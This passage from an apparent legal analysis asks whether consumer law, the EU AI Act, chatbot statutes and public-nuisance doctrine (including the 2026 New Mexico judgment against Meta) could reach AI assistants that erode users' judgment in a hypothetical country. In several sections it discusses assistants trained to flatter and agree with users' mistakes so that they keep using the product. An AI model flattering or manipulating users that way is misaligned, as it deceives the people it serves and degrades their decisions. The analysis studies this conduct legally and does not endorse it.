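The EU's general law on the subject, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, bans a list of specific tricks, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, along with misleading and aggressive practices in general. It also bans any other practice that falls short of professional diligence, the care that a trader in that business should show, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior.

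Under the Directive, the average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is a legal standard, so courts do not determine it by survey. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the European Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. The Directive also gives extra protection to groups whom traders can see are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

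Adults in the invented country have gradually become less observant, but this standard still describes the average consumer as being as observant as before. A trader could therefore print a misleading price and argue that an observant person would have noticed, even though fewer and fewer people do. Courts could lower the standard to match, but then all sellers, including those who have nothing to do with AI, would have to write for less careful readers.

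The word "economic" also limits the law to practices that affect a decision about a product, such as whether to buy it, keep it or pay for more of it. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive interpreted this broadly to include the decision to go on using a service, for example by continuing to scroll. Flattery fits this reading quite well. A provider that trains its assistant to agree with people so that they keep using it influences that decision, and a court could find that a careful trader would not do this without telling them. The Directive would then apply because flattery retains customers, largely regardless of whether it also damages their judgment.

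It is harder to apply these rules to a correct answer given without sources, because the answer neither misleads users about the assistant nor pressures them to keep using it. A regulator could argue that the provider left out important information by not telling users that they may lose their skills if they rely on the assistant. The regulator would have to show that the average consumer needs this information to decide whether to use the product, and might choose differently with it.

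The Commission has acknowledged some of these gaps. In its 2024 review of consumer law, it estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization, and its work program scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text before it became law.

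### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and has done so since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have to establish four things to show illegal manipulation:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
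- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique.

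Training an assistant to agree could satisfy the first condition. The word "purposefully" is a problem if the flattery is only a by-product of training on users' ratings, but the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans recognize that a system may learn manipulative techniques this way without anyone intending it. The case is easier in the invented country because the provider knew what it was doing. The second and third conditions require an actual decision. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery can influence such decisions, and someone who ends a marriage or leaves a job after months of encouragement may have decided differently without it.

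The harm also has to be significant, which is a high bar for a missed error. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time". This is the closest any of these bans comes to naming diffuse cumulative harm, but its effect may be limited for three reasons. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not treat them as binding rules. The phrase comes just after a passage about exploiting vulnerable people, so a company could argue that it applies only to the second ban. Finally, harm that accumulates over time is different from harm that accumulates across people. Four years of flattery may add up to a serious injury for one lonely user, while the 3 million adults who now miss a planted error may each have suffered very little.

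The guidelines help somewhat with the last point. Under them, regulators should consider the scale of the harm, its cumulative effects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. But the guidelines do not bind courts either, and they separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. The recital also exempts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws, and a provider would argue that being pleasant to customers is one of them.

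Under Article 5, the ban's second condition is met only if a manipulative technique impairs people's ability to make informed decisions. An assistant that does all the checking may well impair that ability through deskilling, but giving someone a correct answer is not a manipulative technique. People's decisions may even improve, at least while the assistant is available.

### Reminders, disclosure and dependence

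Some legislatures have written rules specifically for chatbots, mostly after reports of suicides and of teenagers becoming attached to AI companions. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) names statutes in California, New York and Connecticut. California's and New York's are in force.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions, which it defines as systems that simulate a sustained human relationship with a user. The companions must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. Operators also need a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, or about $5.5 million a year, however many people use the product. If the largest provider in the invented country faced that maximum penalty,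 it would pay 37 cents per user per year, far less than New Mexico's $5,000.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

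China has gone further, with rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence, and from using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions.

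The American laws would do almost nothing to protect judgment in the invented country. Its people already know they are using an AI, so a reminder gives them no new information. If each of a typical user's ten daily conversations lasts six minutes, the user spends an hour a day with the assistant and never reaches the three-hour mark. The reminder would reach people who talk all evening but not someone who has stopped checking figures at work. A general assistant might not count as a companion under these laws, although one that remembers its users and discusses their personal problems comes close.

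China's draft best matches the first practice because it addressed the design itself. A provider that trains its assistant to agree so that people keep coming back could find it hard to deny that dependence was a goal. But the draft was about emotional attachment. It was not written to prevent the dependence of an accountant who feels nothing for an assistant but cannot work without it. Enforcement is also especially risky where judgment is concerned, because a government that can punish a company for leading people into "unreasonable" decisions may come to treat criticism of the government as unreasonable.

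### Help that breaks no rule

All of these laws fit flattery better than they fit unexplained answers, mainly because flattery depends on the user not knowing about it. Few people would pay for an assistant if they were told that it agrees with them to keep them subscribed. Consumer law deals well with practices that would stop working if sellers had to disclose them. An honest answer works just as well when users know exactly what they are getting, and most would choose it again.

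An assistant could comply with every rule in this section and still produce the invented country's results. Suppose it corrects its users' mistakes, never flatters them, makes no false promises and provides sources, which few people open. Its users may still become worse at checking, but the seller told them the truth and gave them what they asked for, so it has committed no wrong that consumer law can address.

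A regulator could still object if the provider knew more than its users did. If the provider's own tests show that people lose skills after a year of regular use, withholding the results may be a deceptive omission under American law or a misleading one under the EU Directive. New Mexico's first case was similar, in that the state accused Meta of failing to disclose risks it knew about. But a company that never runs such tests has no results to disclose, so the law would give providers a reason not to test. A duty to test, like the one British financial firms have under the Consumer Duty, would stop providers from avoiding disclosure in this way.

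Even full disclosure by the provider would not repair much on its own. Suppose a prominent warning persuades one user in 20 to start checking things again, and those 1.5 million people recover completely. They would miss the error 40% of the time instead of 50%, so 150,000 more adults would catch it. The other 2.85 million would still miss it, and providers could point out that these users had been warned.

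## Public nuisance and harms with many contributors

A company can create a public nuisance without deceiving any customer, because the claim concerns harm to the public rather than the bargain between seller and buyer. A government can also bring the claim on everyone's behalf. Public nuisance is therefore a natural claim to consider in the invented country, where 3 million more adults miss the planted error and nobody can identify them.

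Public nuisance began in twelfth-century England as a criminal writ against people who encroached on royal property or blocked roads and rivers, according to the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). It later covered ponds that bred malarial mosquitoes, explosives stored in the middle of a city and widespread bad smells. Oklahoma's courts have applied it to an overgrown hedge and to forty cats in one house. Critics consider it hopelessly vague. Beck, in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, quotes a well-known treatise complaining that courts had applied the word "nuisance" to everything "from an alarming advertisement to a cockroach baked in a pie". (Beck's law firm represents an opioid distributor that local governments have sued for public nuisance.)

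### What a government has to prove

Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American judge-made law, conduct is a public nuisance if it unreasonably interferes with a right that all members of the public share. A government that sues therefore has to prove that the defendant acted unreasonably and that this conduct caused interference with a public right. Some courts also require proof that the defendant controlled whatever was doing the harm.

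A government can prove that conduct was unreasonable by showing it broke the law. If the conduct was lawful, a judge weighs its usefulness against the gravity of the harm and people's ability to avoid it, as Keenan (2025) explains for West Virginia in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*. The assistants in the invented country are lawful and 30 million people rely on them, so a court is unlikely to find that they do more harm than good. A government would have a better chance against a single practice, such as training an assistant to agree with users' mistakes, which has few benefits to weigh against the harm.

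A public right belongs to everybody in common, like the right to use a highway. The Restatement gives the example of a polluted stream. If the pollution only stops fifty landowners from using the water on their land, each of them has a private injury. If it kills fish that anyone may catch, it is a public nuisance.

Private nuisance is a different claim, which protects a person's use and enjoyment of their own land, for example against a neighbor's smoke. Product liability is closer to public nuisance, and companies often argue that it should be the only claim available against them. It lets an injured person seek damages because a product was defective or came without an adequate warning. Plaintiffs bring a public nuisance claim to end a condition that harms the community, and Keenan points out that it can help people who never used the product. In the invented country, that could include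 the 20 million non-users.

### Who may sue

An attorney general or a city can sue over a public nuisance without having suffered any injury of its own. A private person can usually sue only over a "special" injury, different in kind from everyone else's. If someone digs a trench across a road, every driver has to take a detour, but the only driver who can sue is one who falls in and breaks a leg.

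Nonprofit hospitals in Maine failed this test in 2025 when they sued companies that had marketed and distributed opioids. The state's highest court held that the hospitals' injuries were not distinct enough from the public's. Employers in the invented country whose bookkeepers let more mistakes through would probably fail too, since nearly every employer there has the same complaint.

In federal court, plaintiffs must also show a "concrete" harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it during the period at issue. The Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm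 and could not sue for damages, even though Congress had given them a right to sue. Someone who has become worse at checking but has not yet missed anything important is in much the same position as those 6,332 people.

*TransUnion* is mostly an obstacle to private lawsuits in federal court. State courts set their own rules on standing, and a state can sue in federal court to protect its residents' general health and well-being.

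Smuha's proposal for the EU would instead let people go to court without proving that they were harmed themselves. One reason to resist this, given by the Supreme Court's majority, is that private plaintiffs do not answer to voters and have no duty to pursue the public interest. An attorney general usually does answer to voters, but if the attorney general is unwilling to sue a popular company, the public has no claim unless someone else can bring one.

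### Lead paint in California

Ten Californian cities and counties won the most important victory for public nuisance claims over products. They sued ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, which had sold lead paint or taken over a company that did. A trial judge ordered the three to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe, and the California Court of Appeal upheld most of that decision in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company et al* (2017).

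To hold the companies liable, the cities and counties had to show that each one promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing of the danger. Making the paint or failing to warn about it was not sufficient. Sherwin-Williams' magazine called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" in 1900. In 1929 NL published a paint book in which children used its lead paint to brighten their playroom. The court was willing to infer actual knowledge from circumstances like these, but only if they showed that a company must have known of the danger, rather than that it should have known.

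The companies argued that lead in private homes causes only private harms. The court answered that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that the community has a public right to "housing that does not poison children". The companies' lack of control over the homes did not matter, because they had helped create the hazard.

The court was equally lenient about shared causation. Each company's promotion had to be a substantial factor in causing the harm, but even "a very minor force" could qualify. The court did not require proof of which company's paint was on which wall, because the companies were liable for encouraging people to use lead paint, whoever made it. Each company was liable for all of the harm because the companies had not shown how to divide it.

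However, the court excluded homes built after 1950, because the evidence of promotion stopped that year and the court refused to assume that old advertisements had led people to buy lead paint for another thirty years. It told the trial judge to recalculate the fund. According to *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (Neltner, 2017), the California Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

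### Opioids in Oklahoma, Ohio and West Virginia

Oklahoma's attorney general brought a similar claim against Johnson & Johnson. A trial judge found that the company had marketed opioids misleadingly and ordered it to pay $465 million toward one year of treatment, prevention and other programs. The state had asked for twenty years of funding, or about $9.3 billion. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021, so the company owed nothing.

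The court reasoned that a public right is more than a large number of private rights, and that people who become addicted suffer individual injuries. Johnson & Johnson also had no control over its drugs after selling them, since doctors prescribed them, pharmacies dispensed them and patients decided how to take them. The company had sold only 3% of the state's prescription opioids, yet the trial judge had made it pay for harm from the other 97% as well. The court worried that such claims might have no limit, and wondered whether sugar manufacturers would be liable for obesity. It quoted an earlier federal court's warning that nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort".

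Ohio's Supreme Court held in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (Deters, 2024) that a state statute had already abolished all public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product, so the court did not reach these questions. The ruling put at risk a $650 million award that two counties had won against Walgreens, CVS and Walmart, according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies*.

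The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding county had sued the three largest US opioid distributors, which together have 90% of the national market. Federal rules require distributors to report suspicious orders. Over about four years, one pharmacy placed 775 orders above the limit its distributor had set for it, and the distributor reported 16. The distributors also often raised a pharmacy's limit when the pharmacy was about to exceed it. The trial judge had ruled for the companies, partly because he thought West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the distribution of opioids.

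Judge Barbara Keenan, writing for the appeals court, held that it could, because public health is a public right and nothing in the state's law excludes harm from a product. The trial judge had also treated the acts of doctors, pharmacists and drug dealers as breaking the chain of causation. Keenan answered that an injury can have several legal causes, and that other people's foreseeable acts do not excuse a company that contributed to it. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider, without finding the distributors liable.

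| Case | Public right | Control after sale | Several contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, lead paint | Housing that does not poison children | Not required | Each company can be liable for the whole |
| Oklahoma, opioids | None, only many private injuries | Required, and missing | A 3% seller cannot answer for the other 97% |
| Ohio, opioids | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |
| West Virginia, opioids | Public health | Foreseeable acts by others are no excuse | An injury can have several legal causes |

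These courts reached different results because they applied different laws. They all considered the damage terrible, and worse conduct does not explain the results, since Johnson & Johnson escaped liability even though the trial judge found its marketing misleading. Ohio's legislature had abolished the claim. Oklahoma's statute is broadly worded, but its courts had spent a century limiting it to crimes and to harms connected with property. California's statute covers anything "injurious to health" that affects a considerable number of people, and a court there can find a nuisance even if no law has prohibited the product, according to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017).

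West Virginia's position is the least certain. The Fourth Circuit asked the state's highest court whether opioid distribution could be a public nuisance. The court declined to answer, though two of its five judges would have said yes, so the Fourth Circuit had to predict the answer. In *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, Alexander (2025) objects that federal courts should not create new state-law claims without guidance from the state's highest court. He also notes that under the newer Restatement (Third), public nuisance is a poor fit for harm from products. The Fourth Circuit's prediction does not bind West Virginia's own courts, so they could still reject the claim.

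### Could AI assistants be a public nuisance?

Control is less of a problem for a government suing an AI company than for one suing a drug company. Johnson & Johnson could not change a pill that was already in someone's bathroom, but an AI company usually runs its assistant on its own or rented servers and can alter or withdraw it at any time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes one such withdrawal. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up this control. Even a provider that keeps it does not control whether users check the answers, and the Oklahoma court might consider that decisive.

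Ohio's statute might not block the claim either, because it applies only to products. The Los Angeles court that heard K.G.M.'s case held that social media platforms are not products, and a court could decide the same about an AI assistant.

It would be harder to identify a public right. The Oklahoma court would probably see 3 million people who have each lost some of their own skill. A government could use California's reasoning to argue that capable jurors and voters are a community resource, like safe housing. If the invented country picks 12 adults at random for a jury, the chance that most of them would miss the planted error is now about 28%, up from about 16%. However, a juror who spots the error can tell the others, and the chance that all 12 would miss it is still below one in 10,000. The rise from 16% to 28% therefore greatly overstates the public's loss, at least where people check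 things together.

The California test would also require actual knowledge of the harm. A provider that had never studied deskilling might escape liability, but one that had found it in its own research and then advertised that users need "never check a figure again" would look more like the paint companies, because it would be promoting a use it knew to be harmful.

If a government got that far, shared causation would be easier to prove than the earlier steps. The smallest provider accounts for 600,000 of the 3 million cases, so its contribution is far more than a very minor force. It could be liable for repairing all of the harm, although it could try to avoid this by proving its own share. AI companies are better placed to prove their shares than paint companies were, because they have usage logs.

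### What abatement can order

The usual remedy for a public nuisance is abatement, which ends or repairs the harmful condition. It does not compensate people for past losses, so California's fund was for making homes safer and would not pay damages to children whom lead paint had already poisoned. Contractors would replace windows and doors coated in lead paint, because opening and closing them produces dust, but would leave intact paint on walls and maintain it. They would also fix water leaks, even though the paint companies had not caused them, because damp makes old paint peel.

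Courts disagree about whether paying for government programs counts as abatement. The Oklahoma Supreme Court said it does not, because people would still be addicted to opioids even if Johnson & Johnson paid for every program. Keenan allowed it in principle, asking how anyone could end such widespread harm without spending money. Huntington and its county want about $2.5 billion for 15 years of prevention, treatment and support. The trial judge would have to check that each part of the plan is reasonably calculated to end the nuisance, and could remove parts or reduce the cost.

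In the invented country, a court could order all three providers to stop rewarding their models for agreeing with mistakes, or to make the models give hints before full answers. It could also make the providers pay to retrain users. Suppose a $50 course restores the skill of anyone who has lost it. The court does not know which 3 million users need the course because of AI, so it would have to offer it to all 15 million who miss the error. That would cost $750 million, or $250 for each case that AI caused. The providers would object to paying for the other 12 million, who would have missed the error anyway.

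Training might not last, either. Once a contractor has replaced a window, the lead paint on it is gone, but someone who relearns to check figures can go back to relying on the assistant the following week. A training fund would therefore do little unless the court also ordered changes to the assistants. That would put a judge in charge of product design, the kind of policymaking the Oklahoma court wanted to leave to legislatures.

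### The authority to stop a harmful system

Legislatures have given regulators little power to stop AI systems. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

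Perez also had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, he looked at whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing. The missing element was mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents, which act on their own, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms.

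Loss of judgment is closest to the informational and societal harms, so the finding suggests that the invented country needs legal powers more than improved off switches. But the study is only indirect evidence, because a slow loss of skill would probably never appear in a collection of incidents. Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone can press when they see somebody fall. Deskilling has no such moment, and a regulator would need years of test results to know that it should act.

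Public nuisance gives a court some of the missing authority, because a judge can order a company to change or end a harmful practice even if no statute mentions it. But the process is very slow. Huntington and its county sued in 2017, and eight years later the appeals court sent their case back to the trial judge. If the invented country's failure rate kept rising by 1.5 points a year, 6 million more adults would miss the error after eight years. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but generally only if the government can already show that it is likely to win.

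## The 2026 New Mexico judgment against Meta and its reach to AI

New Mexico's nuisance case against Meta moved much faster than Huntington's case against the opioid distributors. The state sued in December 2023 and won on August 6, 2026, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court held that Instagram and Facebook had substantially contributed to a public nuisance. The case is a better guide to AI than the lead paint or opioid cases because it concerns lawful online services that people use every day and may harm them gradually.

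A jury had already set a $375 million penalty for Meta's violations of consumer protection law. Judge Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim without a jury, under two versions of nuisance law. A 1963 statute covers anyone who "knowingly" and without lawful authority creates something that injures public health, safety, morals or welfare, or that interferes with public rights. An older, judge-made version does not require knowledge. The jury's verdict helped the state under both versions because it was evidence that Meta had acted unreasonably.

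The statute also lets any private citizen sue in the state's name to end a nuisance, even if the attorney general is unwilling to.

### The polluting factory

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory whose smoke harms a town. They argued that a court may order the factory to stop the emissions and cure the harm already done, but may not close the factory, obstruct production, or make the owner pay far into the future for illnesses the smoke did not cause.

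Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to rule against Meta. The platforms were the factory, posts and advertisements were its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children were the pollution. (In a footnote, Biedscheid doubted that the analogy would last as well as a Kentucky court's 1934 comparison of oil and gas to wild animals.)

The pollution analogy explains how a useful business can be a nuisance. Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms help people keep in touch, give members of marginalized groups a community, and bring customers to small businesses. These benefits did not excuse the harm, but they limited the remedy, because the court had to reduce the harm without making the platforms unworkable or uncompetitive.

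### Crowded hospitals and an unskilled doctor

Meta argued that its services are private and that the state had described many individual injuries, an argument that had succeeded for Johnson & Johnson in Oklahoma. Biedscheid agreed that the state had to show harm to a public right, but found that harm in the burden on public institutions. A state education official testified that every school superintendent in New Mexico had reported social media as a problem. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed. Police needed a warrant to read roughly 75% of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation because nobody at Meta had reviewed them.

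The weakness in this reasoning is that almost any injury that is common enough will fill hospitals and occupy the police, so a public right defined this way excludes very little. The Oklahoma Supreme Court's question about sugar and obesity would be hard to answer in New Mexico.

Biedscheid also relied on a separate ground, injury to the public's health, safety and welfare, and supported it with *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere*, a 1940 decision of the New Mexico Supreme Court. The state had asked for an injunction against someone practicing medicine illegally and without skill. A trial judge dismissed the request, but the Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a person who treats the public "from day to day" while ignorant of the fundamentals of medicine endangers a whole community. Biedscheid cited the case to show that a public nuisance in New Mexico need not involve land or a public place.

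*Compere* is useful for AI because each visit to the unskilled doctor was private, but many such visits together endangered the community, much as many separate conversations caused the loss in the invented country. But the doctor was breaking the law and giving bad treatment, so the case would support a claim against an assistant that gives dangerous medical advice much better than a claim against one whose correct answers make people careless.

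### Other companies and other causes

New Mexico's model jury instruction defines a cause as something that contributes to the harm, alone or together with other causes, and has a "significant link" to it. As in California, the sentence requiring that the harm would not have happened without that cause is optional. Biedscheid also followed the California lead paint decision, so it did not help Meta that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more often than Instagram. Another company's conduct would have excused Meta only if it had been an independent cause that broke the link between Meta and the harm, and Biedscheid found no evidence of that.

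Meta also pointed to the many other causes of unhappiness among New Mexico's teenagers, including abuse, violence and poor neighborhoods. Biedscheid answered with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule from injury law, under which someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. Meta was likewise responsible for all the harm it caused these teenagers, even if their other troubles had made them more vulnerable.

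The rule concerns how much a defendant owes for an injury it caused, so it cannot show that the defendant caused one. In the invented country, it would help users who were already poor at checking and became worse, but it would not make the AI companies responsible for the 12 million users who would have missed the planted error even without AI.

### A liability ruling that Section 230 did not stop

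Meta claimed immunity under Section 230. Biedscheid applied a three-part test, under which a company is immune if it provides an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from somebody else.

No binding decision settled whether Section 230 made Meta immune, so Biedscheid relied on rulings from other courts. Nevada's highest court had allowed a claim that TikTok built addictive features to keep children on its app. One federal appeals court had allowed a claim about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Another had considered the case of a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video, and it treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Since New Mexico was also suing over design, Biedscheid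 held that Meta was not immune.

### What the order changed and what it left alone

Bowling reported that the state's experts estimated a 15-year repair plan would cost about $3.7 billion, and that the state wanted Meta to pay $953 million of that. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million: $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening, $33 million for awareness and prevention, $15 million for referrals, and $9 million for running and evaluating the programs.

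The fund can pay for only five years of work. Biedscheid rejected the 15-year plan because it would "necessarily involve treating harms beyond those that exist today", and abatement covers only existing harm and the present risk of further harm. For the same reason, Meta does not have to pay for new hospitals or clinics. Biedscheid also reduced the amount because other companies share responsibility.

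The rest of the order also lasts five years. For users under 18 in New Mexico, it treats Meta's features very differently.

| Feature | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | Stop them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with a few exceptions |
| Like counts | Hide them unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time on Instagram and Facebook | Limit it to 90 hours a month in total |
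| AI chatbots | Prevent romantic or sexualized conversations |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Nothing |
| Design of recommendation algorithms | Nothing |

The last two rows are surprising, because Biedscheid had found that these features make the platforms "irresistibly compelling" for many users and that the algorithms can draw people into harmful loops. Yet paragraph 173 grants no relief on the design of the algorithms. (Elsewhere, the order does forbid Meta to recommend a teenager's account to adults who have no connection with them.)

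Biedscheid objected to the state's requests for three reasons. They were "vague and aspirational" and contained nothing the court could measure. They would have interfered with Meta's business so much that granting them would be like putting a factory in receivership. They would also have changed how the platforms display other people's content, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. The whole industry uses infinite scroll and autoplay, so restricting them only at Meta could have damaged the company unfairly. Biedscheid therefore left these features to legislatures and regulators.

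The state was therefore able to prove that Meta's design was a nuisance despite Section 230, but the law helped keep the most important parts of that design in place. Biedscheid instead ordered Meta to give users safety information. Meta must show a banner linking to safety materials at least once a week to users under 18 and once a month to adults. New users under 18 also receive a safety screen every day for their first 30 days.

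This is hard to reconcile with the reason for refusing the 15-year plan. Limiting the fund to existing harm makes sense if the injunction stops the source of that harm. But the algorithms will keep running, and a child who joins Instagram in 2032 may need treatment after the funding has ended. Biedscheid would reply that the court did as much as its powers allowed. That may be true, but the fund would still not cover that child's treatment.

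The chatbot terms are short, but the reasoning behind them could matter for other AI products. Meta expressed surprise that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, although it had spent much of the trial describing how they evade its safety tools. Biedscheid held that such misuse was foreseeable and "reasonably expected". A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that told users to verify every answer and then blamed them for not doing so.

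### The appeal and the multistate settlement

Meta planned to appeal, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *Meta Ordered To Pay $567M In NM Case* (2026). No appeals court had ruled by early December. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Because the judgment comes from a trial court, judges elsewhere can borrow its reasoning but do not have to follow it, even if it survives. Raúl Torrez, the attorney general, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what the state can do to protect children online, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

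Twenty days after the ruling, Meta reached a settlement with 47 other states, Washington, D.C., and three territories that could cost it up to $17.1 billion (Georgia Attorney General, *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, 2026). A separate deal with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). A trial involving four of the states was in its second week when Meta settled (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). A federal judge in Oakland approved the settlement the same day, which gave Meta six months to change its products (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

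Some of the settlement's terms go further than New Mexico's. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and an independent auditor for five years. Biedscheid had refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure. But the settlement lacks New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors, and Torrez is drafting state legislation on chatbots. The advocacy group Fairplay was disappointed that the settlement also leaves on by default the algorithms that can lead children to predators and harmful content.

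The settlement includes a provision meant to address competition, which had worried Biedscheid. Deese (2026) reported in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if rival companies adopt comparable protections. The incentive is odd because Meta owes more if its rivals agree, though it pays the full amount only once it is less likely to lose teenagers to them. Meta (2026) has publicly asked TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because, it says, teenagers move between dozens of apps a day.

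Because Meta settled, the federal court never decided whether the states were right. A government suing an AI company could point to the settlement to show that such cases can be worth bringing, but could not cite it as precedent on nuisance.

### Who would pay for missed errors?

If the invented country's attorney general sued the three AI companies under New Mexico's law, the country would need to find public institutions that bear the cost of people's weaker judgment, as New Mexico did with its schools, hospitals and police.

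The tax office is a good candidate. Suppose that each of the 50 million adults files a return every year, that one return in 20 contains a mistake, and that people check their returns without AI help. Before the assistants arrived, people missed 40% of these mistakes, or 1 million a year. Users of the assistants now miss half of theirs, which raises the total to 1.15 million. The tax office therefore has 150,000 more returns to correct each year. If each correction costs $100, the public pays an extra $15 million a year.

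A company would reply that people also use assistants to prepare their returns. If users made mistakes in 4% of returns instead of 5%, the total would fall back to 1 million, and the tax office would have no additional work. The state would therefore have to measure the burden directly, because it could not infer it from the planted-error test. It would have similar difficulty with courts and hospitals, which might receive more errors from careless people but fewer from people who had used AI well.

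New Mexico's witnesses could link harm to its cause more easily than witnesses in a case about AI and judgment could. A teacher can see that a student is looking at Instagram, and a psychiatrist can ask a patient about it. An official who finds a wrong number in a tax return can't tell whether the person who missed it was out of practice, was tired or had always been bad at arithmetic.

The attorney general could instead rely on the part of the statute about public welfare, which does not require an overloaded institution. "Welfare" is broad enough to include a population's ability to notice errors, but also physical fitness or a sense of direction, so a careful judge would want a reason to limit the term. *Compere* offers one, because the 1940 court was concerned with serious danger to people's health and lives. Nurses losing the ability to notice errors would meet that standard more easily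 than people losing the same ability when they read restaurant bills.

### Highly probable, or only contingent

According to paragraph 88 of the judgment, a New Mexico court can act before a nuisance has happened if it is "highly probable" that the defendant's conduct will cause one. The court should not issue a permanent injunction against dangers that are "doubtful, eventual, or contingent", a phrase from a 1934 case. Biedscheid found that the harm to teenagers was already happening and was a highly probable result of how Meta runs its platforms.

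If the comparison between users and non-users is sound, the loss of skill in the invented country has also already happened. Uncertainty about its size might not matter much. If the true risk ratio is 1.10 instead of 1.25, the assistants still caused more than a million adults to miss the error. Biedscheid would have found that Meta's practices harm teenagers even without exact percentages, because it is easy to understand how notifications at all hours lead to lost sleep. It is just as easy to understand how people lose practice when a machine checks everything for them.

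However, missing a planted error in a test does not yet injure the public. The public is injured only when someone working without their assistant misses a real mistake and no colleague or computer can catch it afterward. Each of these conditions will sometimes hold in a country of 50 million people, so some public injury is close to certain. Whether there is enough of it to count as a nuisance is contingent in the way the court warned about in the 1934 case.

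Real countries have much weaker evidence. The best experiments on independent work were very short, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. A judge who applied paragraph 88 faithfully today should conclude that a lasting decline in adults' judgment is still doubtful. The evidence on flattery is somewhat better, though no one has shown that its effects last or burden the public.

### When the company's own model writes the answer

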